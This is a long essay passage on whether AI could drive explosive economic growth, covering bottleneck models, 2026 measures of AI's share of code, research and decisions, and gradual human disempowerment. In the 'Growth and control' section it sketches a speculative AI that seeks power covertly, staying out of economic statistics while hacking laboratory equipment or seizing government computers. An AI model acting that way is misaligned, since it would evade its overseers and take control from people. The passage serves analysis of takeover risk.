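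Some evidence for gradual acceleration doesn't depend on estimates of ancient income. If more people produce more ideas, isolated regions with larger populations should have advanced further. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BC. They ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by population at the start. Chance would produce that match once in 120 times, but with only five regions, a single mistaken ranking would weaken the result considerably.

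The slowdown is harder to dismiss than the ancient data because recent figures are much more reliable. No doubling since 1975 has been faster than the one that ended that year. Income per person in the United States, which economists often use to represent the most advanced economies, has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. In a survey that Davidson cites, experts expected world income per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100. Each thought it at least 90% likely that the rate would stay below 5%, though they were not asked about advanced AI.

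Davidson attributes the slowdown to falling birth rates. Before about 1880, extra output fed more people, who had more ideas, and those ideas raised output further. People in rich countries then began to have fewer children as they became richer, so extra output no longer led to a larger population. Growth in these countries stopped accelerating at about the time this explanation predicts.

It is less clear why growth then stayed so constant. Davidson thinks the most plausible theory is that new ideas have become harder to find, while the number of researchers has grown just fast enough to compensate. That would be a coincidence, and it would imply that growth will slow as the world's population levels off. Roodman points out that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, without a similar fall in the growth of income per person.

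AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether the long acceleration or the recent slowdown deserves more weight. The history shows that two centuries of steady growth are too short a record to rule out another large change, but it can't support a specific date such as 2047.

### How AI could restart the acceleration

A country that doubles its workers and factories can double its output by copying what it already does, because any number of factories can use the same design. If the designs also improve, output more than doubles. Growth can therefore accelerate if extra output leads to more labour, machines and ideas all at once.

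Today's machines need people to use them, which limits how much output can grow by adding more machines. Davidson illustrates this by imagining that more and more good laptops are made and handed out around the world. People would get more done at first, but eventually nobody would be left to use another laptop. AI that could do people's jobs would remove that limit, because total labour would be the sum of human and AI labour, and companies could buy more AI labour. The process that Davidson thinks broke down around 1880 could then start again, with growth in output leading to more AI systems instead of more children.

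Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, survey economic models of how AI could affect growth. Depending on the model, AI could lower growth, raise it to a new constant rate, make it accelerate forever, or make output infinite by a certain date. Infinite output is physically impossible, and even steady growth can't continue forever, so the models can only describe the period before land, energy or something else runs short.

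Much depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily companies can replace one input with another. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers and companies respond by using 2% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. If it is below 1, a shortage of workers eventually stops growth no matter how many machines there are, but if it is well above 1, machines can keep the economy growing without more workers. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that it was well below 1 in the past, but those estimates are for machines that needed people to run them.

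Even machines that need no workers might not bring 30% annual growth. In the simplest model, the growth rate equals the share of output that people save, multiplied by the yearly output of each dollar's worth of machines. If people save 20% and machines worth $3 produce $1 a year, the economy grows by 6.7% a year. To reach 30% with the same saving, those machines would have to produce $4.50 a year. Machines would need to become much better or much cheaper, because adding more of the same ones would not raise the growth rate.

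Computers have become cheaper very quickly. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson supposes that their price halves every two years and that they become able to do any human job. In his example, economic growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year. *The Economics of p(doom)* similarly projects that, with full automation, growth could approach 20–30% a year, the historical growth rate of computing power, assuming there is enough energy and other equipment to match.

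Automated research would speed up growth further. If ideas keep getting harder to find, steady progress requires ever more researchers, and the human population can't supply them for long. Companies could add AI researchers as fast as they could afford to build and run them. Davidson finds that, with realistic figures, the extra researchers more than offset the difficulty of finding new ideas if AI can replace people in both research and production.

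Davidson also lists possible obstacles, including regulation, the supply of raw materials and experiments that take a fixed amount of time. But companies and governments would have huge incentives to remove them, and success in one country might be enough. China's economy has grown by 10% a year, although it was catching up with richer countries, and some businesses grow by 30%. He gives a probability of more than one third that AI able to do every human job more cheaply would lead to explosive growth. He calls the arguments about obstacles inconclusive and says he spent very little time on them.

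### Tasks that AI can't do

The main objection is that a few tasks could hold back all the others. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) argues that growth depends less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". It builds on the economist William Baumol's idea of cost disease. When machines make some goods very cheap, people spend a smaller part of their income on them, and whatever machines can't improve becomes a larger part of the economy. For example, farming has become far more productive, and its share of GDP has fallen towards zero.

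A simple formula shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose half of all tasks are automated and people do the other half:

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/A + 0.5/H)

Y is total output, A is the output of the automated tasks and H is the output of the human ones. The elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of task is one half. The table keeps H at 1 and lets AI do more and more:

| A (automated tasks) | H (human tasks) | Y (total output) | Share of spending on automated tasks |
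| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2.00 | 0% |

However much AI produces, total output can at most double. If everyone who lost a job to AI moved to the human tasks and doubled H, output could at most quadruple, but this move could happen only once. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as people got better at their own tasks.

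The last column shows the problem with weighting influence by spending, because AI receives only 1% of the money when A is 100.

The limit also depends on how many tasks remain unautomated. If AI automated 95% of tasks instead of half, the same formula would allow output to rise 20-fold. By DeLong's figures, average income rose about 33-fold between 1800 and 2000, so this would be roughly on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. If the 20-fold rise took 30 years, growth would average about 10% a year. AI could therefore pass Karnofsky's rough test while falling far short of Cotra's threshold.

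Aghion and his co-authors show that growth can be slow even if no task is permanently protected from automation. In one of their simulations, AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Almost every task is eventually automated, but growth settles at 2% a year and people still receive about two thirds of all income.

Hanson also considered what would happen if people kept some jobs, perhaps because customers value being served by a person. If these jobs earned 5% of income, the economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18. The effect is so small because his model uses an elasticity of 1, at which plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Hanson therefore disagrees with Aghion and his co-authors largely about the value of this elasticity, which nobody has been able to measure for an economy with AI that can do most jobs.

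### Recent estimates

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, so the tasks left to humans limit GDP even more than they would at one half. If office-type work accounts for a third of GDP, AI that did all of it with unlimited productivity would raise GDP by only 18% with an elasticity of 0.3, but would more than triple it with an elasticity of 0.75. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so unlimited free software would add 2% with an elasticity of one half and less with 0.3.

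They also tried to estimate how much past growth came from automation. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in their total factor productivity up to 2023 would have been lost. They then simulated the future in two ways:

- If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate.
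- If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

These results depend on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call heroic. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research to identify which tasks companies had automated each year. From this, they estimated that machines had improved faster than people by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum would be only 0.1 points. Their second simulation also shows that a model that gives bottlenecks a large role can still produce explosive growth.

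Some economists expect AI to add less to growth in the near future. Jones and Tonetti report that in 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, also in 2024, questioned some of his choices of data and estimated 0.7 points. Over ten years, the first estimate would make the economy about 1% more productive and the second about 7%. Neither increase would meet any of the growth definitions, though neither estimate accounts for what AI has become able to do since 2024.

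Those who expect little growth can also point to the history of computing. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's remark that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, though its user is not 100 million times more productive. American growth stayed at about 2% over that period. The comparison is a good argument against expecting computing power to turn directly into output, but it is less relevant to AI that could replace the user.

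On the other side, Jones and Tonetti mention 2025 models by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, and by the research group Epoch AI, in which explosive growth is possible because AI automates both production and the search for ideas. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest case it attributes to Jones. The author expects automation earlier than Jones is willing to imagine, and also disagrees with him about how tightly bottlenecks will limit growth. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) likewise attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to bottlenecks.

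The economists have the better evidence about partial automation, since computers and farm machinery have both followed the pattern they describe. That evidence doesn't show what would happen if AI also learned the last essential tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy that will eventually automate everything is indistinguishable for 75 years from one that never will. Growth figures would therefore be a poor guide to whether full automation was coming.

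### Growth and control

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects to using economic growth as the sign of the transition at all. In his 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that people could lose their chance to change the outcome before AI had much effect on world output. GDP measures what people buy and sell, and an AI system that gained control of a government's computers, or of the laboratory that trains the next AI, might add nothing to it.

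A comment in LessWrong's discussion of Davidson's report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, describes two ways an AI might seek power. It could earn a great deal of money by doing useful work, which would raise growth, or it could stay quiet and hack into laboratory equipment to build what it needed. Whether economists saw explosive growth first would depend on which route was faster or more reliable. The scenario is speculative, but it requires only an AI with a reason to hide, which would also be a reason to avoid activities that show up in economic statistics.

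Influence could also pass to AI openly while bottlenecks kept growth low. Jones and Tonetti suggest that some work may stay human for decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and playing professional sport. This work could hold back GDP for a long time, but the people who do it don't command armies or decide what laboratories study.

Bottlenecks can even make AI more dangerous. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that when every step in a process is essential, someone can do great harm by disrupting just one. A criminal with AI that is superhuman at programming might attack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before that AI made anyone much richer.

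Growth could also be very fast while people kept control. In Hanson's model, wages can fall below what a person needs to live on, but people as a whole still grow rich if they keep a constant share of the world's capital. If the machines also pursued their owners' aims, nearly all of AI's influence would be delegated. In the same economy, someone who owned nothing and lived on wages would be ruined. We could not detect either outcome from the growth rate.

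Such control would be hard to keep. At 30% annual growth, a law that took five years to pass would apply to an economy 3.7 times as large as when the debate began. *The Economics of p(doom)* argues that slow human decisions would severely limit growth, so companies that left decisions to AI would beat those that didn't. This argument is strong for routine decisions but weaker for general aims, which people could set less often and which matter more for control. In the paper's best scenario, AI takes over all the important decisions, but it wants people to flourish, and they become enormously rich.

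Growth of 30% a year would still be strong evidence that machines were doing most of the world's work, because neither the number of workers nor their skills could increase that fast. Ordinary growth is much weaker evidence that people are still in charge. Karnofsky forecasts growth and human influence separately. If AI that can automate science and technology arrives this century, he gives at least a 50% chance that people will soon afterwards no longer be "the main force in world events".

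## How much influence runs through AI in 2026

No statistical office publishes AI's share of influence, so an estimate for 2026 has to start from figures collected for other reasons. Most of these are activity shares, which measure how much AI wrote, suggested or carried out. There is far less evidence about how much would be lost without AI. Many of the figures come from companies that sell AI and are reporting on its use in their own offices.

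### Software

The best figures are for software. The table's figures for Anthropic come from the company's *When AI builds itself*. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* covers Google and a survey by the software company Sonar. Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026) covers a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. The figures from all four companies are activity shares.

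| Whose code | Numerator | Denominator | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Lines written by its AI, Claude | Lines merged into the company's codebase | Over 80% |
| Google, April 2026 | Code that AI generated and engineers approved | New code at Google | 75% |
| JetBrains survey, 2026 | Code that AI generated | New code | 47% |
| Sonar survey, 2025 | Code that AI generated or significantly helped with | Code the respondents contributed | 42% |

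AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The share at Anthropic was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its programming agent, Claude Code.

The percentages depend heavily on what counts as code. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code that never reach the company's products. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended a 90% figure in 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the share of merged lines was closer to 50%. In January 2026, leading engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI said that AI wrote all of their own code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*).

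A large AI share doesn't necessarily mean people write less. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day and now merges 800. If Claude writes 80% of them, the other 160 are more than the engineer wrote before. If Claude writes 90%, only 80 are left, and other software may have generated some of those.

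To find AI's removal share, we would need to know what the engineers could do without it. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff to estimate this. The median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Losing AI would therefore reduce their output by three quarters, a removal share of 75%. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. If AI only doubled their output, its removal share would be 50%.

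The human removal share is harder to estimate but probably still very high, because people give Claude its goals. However, people do less of the checking than they used to. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before anyone merges them, and the company says human review has become a bottleneck. If engineers start approving code mainly because the automated reviewer found nothing wrong, their approval will add much less human influence.

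### Research

Anthropic also measures how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how people and AI had done the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated each task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that Claude "led" 26% of the measured work in August, up from 1% in March. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work in August, but none of it was fully autonomous. These percentages are shares of activity, and AI graded the work as well as doing much of it. Nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the measurement.

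By mid-August, OpenAI's research teams used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Agents therefore accounted for about 76% of all working days. However, a researcher can start five agents on the same problem and throw away four of the results, which would raise the share without producing more research.

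OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company's AI can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model. Under Moon and Boudreaux's coalition method, AI's share of these decisions would be zero, even though it does most of the work leading up to them.

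Two Anthropic experiments give some idea of how much of this judgement AI could take over. In the first, AI agents looked for ways a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong one could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

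The second experiment used 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which knew how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's proposal above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' proposals higher only about 20% of the time. Anthropic did not pick the moments at random, so the results don't show how often AI would make the better choice on an ordinary working day.

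In 2026, AI solved problems in mathematics and computer science that people had failed to solve for decades, with widely varying amounts of human guidance. In October, an internal Claude model found the main algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long computers need to solve hard logic problems. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that the model found the algorithm without human input.

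The same month, OpenAI published solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). People had a larger part in Google DeepMind's proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, posted in December. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the team of AI agents that did the work, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026).

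People also checked some of the results that AI found. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026).

None of these results gives us AI's share of mathematics. OpenAI solved 372 of the 4,000 problems it tried, a success rate of about 9%. To calculate a share, we would have to count all the important mathematics of 2026, including everything people proved on their own, and nobody has done that. For the Erdős conjecture, AI's removal share is close to 100% in the short run, since people had failed to disprove it for 80 years. The share of any one AI system can be much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis separately, so the world would have lost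 little if only one of the two companies' models had existed.

A proof also has little influence outside mathematics until it changes what somebody does. In July, Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, July 2026). HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day (PostQuantum.com, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, September 2026). Many of OpenAI's 372 results may be deeper mathematics than this attack but affect the world less.

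### Everyday use

More than a billion people use AI, about one in eight worldwide. This figure counts every user equally, whether they ask for a recipe once a month or consult a chatbot before every important decision.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that in July 2025 about 700 million people sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or roughly 26 each. More than 70% of the messages were unrelated to paid work. Practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. About half of the messages asked for information or advice, which the user could ignore.

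Anthropic (2026) studies conversations from November 2025 in more detail by asking Claude about anonymised transcripts, including how difficult the task was, how much freedom the user gave the AI and whether the AI succeeded. Stanford researchers have since used Anthropic's data to study how much control people keep. According to a summary on the investment site Webull, people set the direction while Claude assisted in nearly three quarters of conversations, and they usually adapted its answers before using them. Legal and financial questions were especially likely to have serious consequences.

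These findings suggest that most of AI's influence in everyday life is still delegated. But the researchers see only the transcripts. If someone asks whether to sign a lease, the transcript shows who chose the topic and how good the advice was, but usually not whether the person signed. It also can't show what the person would have done if they had asked a friend or used a search engine instead, and the removal share depends on that.

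People delegate larger tasks when they use agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that OpenAI's agent, Codex, had more than five times as many active users at the end of June 2026 as at the start of the year. The share of individual users who asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Nobody can follow three agents as closely as a single conversation, so these users probably leave many more small decisions to AI.

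### Paid work

The best estimate of the activity share for paid work is still the August 2024 figure of 0.5–3.5% of American working hours. The share is probably higher now, especially because programmers use AI so heavily. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, half a normal working week. Few other occupations seem to use AI that much.

White-collar job losses are an uncertain measure of AI's effect. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, November 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap came from companies not hiring people rather than laying them off, and the report lists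 AI only as a possible cause.

The numerator is the gap between the trend and the actual number of jobs. The United States has about 160 million jobs, so even if AI caused the whole gap, its share would be just under 1%. This measure differs from both an activity share and a removal share, because AI could do a great deal of work without replacing anyone. At Anthropic, for instance, Claude writes most of the code while engineers direct and review it. The estimate depends on whether white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old rate without AI. Higher interest rates or too much hiring just after the pandemic could also have slowed that growth.

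### Decisions taken without a person

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for patients up to the 500th. After that, doctors check a weekly sample.

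For the first 100 patients, the AI only recommends a cream, and a doctor must agree before the patient gets it. From patient 101, the AI's decisions take effect at once. Its activity share stays about the same, but people can no longer stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. Another company's AI already renews nearly 200 common medicines in Utah. Both pilots handle a tiny share of the billions of prescriptions Americans fill each year, and they matter more as a sign of what regulators will allow.

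AI agents already make far more decisions in software than people review. Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions in August 2026, and another automated system screened every one before it took effect, blocking about one in 47,000. IT之家 reports that a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, but people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. Most of the billion decisions, though, were probably as minor as which file to open.

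Automated trading shows why counting decisions can be misleading. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2016 that high-frequency trading, in which very fast programs buy and sell shares, made up roughly 55% of trading volume on American stock markets. A program that trades the same share a hundred times in a day adds a hundred times as much to that volume as a pension fund that buys one share and keeps it for ten years. But the pension fund gets to vote on who runs the company. Many trading programs also follow fixed rules, so they are closer to the thermostat than to the driverless taxi.

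Content ranking has a large activity share too. In 2018, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said recommendations accounted for more than 70% of the time people spent watching videos on the site. The removal share is smaller to the extent that people would have watched the same or similar videos without the recommendations.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first, for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the sites, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. The experiment can't show what would happen if nobody had a ranked feed, because politicians and newspapers were still writing posts to suit the ranking.

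### What the figures leave out

When AI makes something easier to produce, people produce much more of it, and the extra output may be worth very little. Programmers saved about a billion changes to code on the website GitHub in 2025. By the middle of 2026 they were saving 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year, but software is very unlikely to have improved 14 times as fast. Johnston and colleagues found that the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. If most of that output was drafts that nobody read, it had almost no influence.

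These figures could also understate AI's influence. One sentence of AI advice to a head of state could matter more than a million lines of AI-written code, but it would not show up in any of them. There are no comparable figures for governments or armed forces, where a few decisions can affect everyone else.

A simple calculation can still set a rough limit on the total. If work, research, armed force, government and culture have equal weights, and AI's share is a generous 70% in research and in culture and 10% in work and in government, then AI would need 90% of armed force to average one half. No army is known to have handed over nearly all its decisions to AI. Giving research and culture more weight could push the total above one half, but not if the state and ordinary work still counted for much. AI's share of deliberate influence is therefore probably well under half, though it is growing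 quickly in a few places.

A public dashboard, *Tracking AI Influence*, tries to follow the growth of AI's influence in the economy, culture and society, alongside related news. It focuses on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose their influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in its institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which developed this idea, argues that replacing human labour and thinking can weaken direct controls, such as voting and consumer choice, and the indirect control people have because institutions depend on them.

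The dashboard rightly covers the whole of society, including companionship and governance, which AI companies mostly leave out of their measurements. But indicators of AI use are not enough for its purpose. A city could use AI to draft every letter it sends while its voters and officials keep all the power they had before. Better indicators would measure what people can still do. They might include how often officials overturn an AI's recommendation, how long a hospital could operate without AI, or how much of a government's revenue comes from taxes on wages. If that last figure fell sharply, a government would have less reason to care whether its citizens could work.

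### The definitions in December 2026

The same evidence gives different answers under different definitions:

| Definition | December 2026 | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison with the two revolutions | Undecidable | A transition may have begun, but nobody can know its size yet |
| Science test | Not met | AI has solved mathematics problems unaided, but it hasn't developed a technology that people credit with such a transition |
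| Work test | Not met | Much of the world's work is physical, and AI still needs people in most office jobs |
| AI-based technology | Not met | No AI weapon or surveillance system has caused a change that large |
| Full automation | Not met | People still do most paid work |
| Radical change in welfare, wealth or power | Met | AI only has to be capable of leading to such a change |
| Tenfold faster growth if AI were fully used | Undecidable | Estimates of what full use would add differ too much |
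| Explosive growth | Not met | The world economy isn't growing anywhere near 30% a year |
| Productivity growth at three to five times the average | Not met | Most firms had noticed no effect on productivity by early 2026 |
| Three levels | Partly met | AI has probably reached the lowest level in software, but neither of the others |
| Irreversible change across all of society | Not met | Most institutions still work much as they did before |
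| More than half of deliberate influence | Not met | AI's share is large in only a few domains |

AI most clearly meets the weakest definition. In its first weeks of use in a security project, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious weaknesses in some of the world's most important software. Attackers with a model that good could do enormous damage, so it seems fair to say that AI could radically change who has power. Someone with a high enough threshold for "radical" could disagree.

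The result for software is also debatable, because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone require a change that no group could reverse. Programmers could still write code by hand today, so the change is not yet irreversible as electricity is. But a company that gave up AI would fall behind its competitors, and no group could persuade all of them to stop using it, which is closer to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's example of nuclear weapons.

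Whether AI passes the work test depends heavily on the word "unaided". At Anthropic, Claude at least collaborates on over 90% of the measured research but does none of it fully autonomously. If Karnofsky's test allowed human supervision, AI might already be close to passing it for many well-paid office jobs, and therefore for a large part of the world's wages. It would still be far from passing for half of the world's jobs, since so many people work in farming, construction, factories or care.

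We can't tell whether AI meets Cotra's growth test, mainly because of the disagreement about bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti have two results for AI that does all office-type work, an 18% rise in GDP and a tripling. The 18% rise would fall far short of tenfold faster growth, while a tripling over four years would exceed it, at about 32% a year. AI can't yet do all office-type work, so today's systems would probably fail the test, but nobody can check this by looking at actual growth.

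### Karnofsky's estimate after ten years

In May 2016, Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that estimate, and highly confident that it would support a probability of at least 1%. Muehlhauser later gave the end date as 2036. By December 2026, a little over half of the 20 years had passed, and AI had not met any of the three tests in Karnofsky's detailed definition.

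This alone is weak evidence about whether he was right. If the chance was 10%, spread evenly over the 20 years, there was about a 95% chance that nothing would happen in the first 10. Someone who believed the original figure and had no other new evidence would now put the chance at about 5% for the remaining years.

Most of what has happened since, however, supports Karnofsky's reasons. He thought it was an open question whether AI would need a huge number of specialised insights or just a few general methods that worked for a wide range of tasks. His evidence for general methods was recent progress in deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. This progress included image and speech recognition and AlphaGo, a program that had just beaten a top professional at the board game Go. His main technical advisers were Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He saw a real possibility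 that deep learning, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs of similar importance, would be enough for transformative AI.

Karnofsky also noted that researchers had struggled to combine deep learning with logical reasoning. Ten years later, models based on deep learning write most of the code at Google and solve open problems in mathematics. One general method has therefore worked on very different tasks, including the kind that looked hardest for it in 2016. This is a strong reason to put the chance for the next ten years well above 5%, and 10% now looks more likely to be too low than too high. Even in 2036 we won't be able to tell whether the estimate was right, because "at least 10%" is consistent with a transition either happening or not happening.

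In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026).

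These dates are well after 2036, but the milestone is in some ways much harder than Karnofsky's work test. AI that did most office work as well as an average employee, at a similar cost, might account for half of the world's wages but still fail to beat the best judges, novelists or diplomats. The forecasters also answered before GPT-6 Astra and the autumn's mathematical results. A median date of 2050 allows a substantial chance of an earlier one, so someone who agreed with the panel could still find Karnofsky's 10% reasonable.

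## What follows if a large share of influence passes to AI

Farming and steam both moved influence from some groups of people to others. Farmers pushed foragers off the land, and rulers gained a harvest they could tax. During industrialisation, factory owners gained on landowners, while handloom weavers lost most of their bargaining power. Fields and steam engines had no aims of their own, and their owners needed people to sow and harvest the crops, stoke the engines and tend the machines. Those workers could run away, strike or rebel.

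If AI can do most people's work, owners and rulers may stop needing them. If it also makes the decisions, some of its influence may be autonomous, serving aims that no person chose. A large AI share could therefore leave humanity as a whole with little influence, or give a few people nearly all of it. It could also give most people more say than they have now.

### Why institutions serve people at all

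Kulveit and colleagues make the best-known argument that people could slowly lose their influence, which they build from six claims. The first is that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, although nothing guarantees this. States have, for example, seized property and murdered their own citizens, sometimes after only a few years of political change.

They next argue that these institutions serve people as well as they do for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the institutions can't run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for over a century. Most people have money because companies need their work, and companies mostly make what people want in order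 to earn that money.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Rulers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies. Even a dictator depends on police and soldiers who can refuse orders. Rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or similar sources instead of taxes, depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

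Customs and ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI wrote, recommended and discussed most of what people read, a harmful ideology could keep spreading no matter how badly its followers fared.

The third claim is that people lose both kinds of control when AI replaces them. A strike achieves little if the employer can run the factory without the strikers, and a government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies loses little when its citizens become poorer. The fourth is that AI would be better than people at pursuing whatever institutions already reward, including things that harm people. For example, a social media company that profits from attention could use AI to make its posts more addictive.

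According to the fifth claim, losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state make one another worse. A company that grows rich by replacing its workers with AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, then profit further from more favorable laws. Remedies can also move the problem from one area to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy food without a job, but they depend for their living on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

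The final claim is that people would probably end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Competition could lead to this even if no AI system plans it or wants power. A company that waits for human approval may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps people in charge of its economy or army may fall behind its rivals.

Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they also lose what they need to live or to be free:

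| Part of society | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economy | People grow richer, but AI makes most economic decisions and most activity serves its operations | AI outbids people for land and energy, and they can't afford necessities |
| Culture | Human art flourishes in a small corner of a culture that AI mostly produces | AI spreads ideologies that harm people, who can no longer understand or resist them |
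| State | Elections continue and services improve, but politicians rely on AI to write and explain the laws | The state treats its citizens as a threat or a nuisance |

Many Indigenous peoples in North America are an example of relative disempowerment in culture. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists produce more elaborate work and reach more people, but their cultures have little influence on the countries around them.

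*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that people's loss of influence is permanent only if they have also lost every realistic way to regain it.

### Would everyone lose influence?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson, who also wrote the report on explosive growth, accepts that most people could lose a great deal but doubts that everyone would, as long as AI did what people wanted. Wages might disappear, but somebody would still own the AI systems and receive the income from them, and could have AI invest it. If AI systems earned wages, competition between easily copied systems might push those wages down to the systems' running costs, and governments could tax any surplus. Human owners would then have most of the money and could decide what kind of culture was worth producing.

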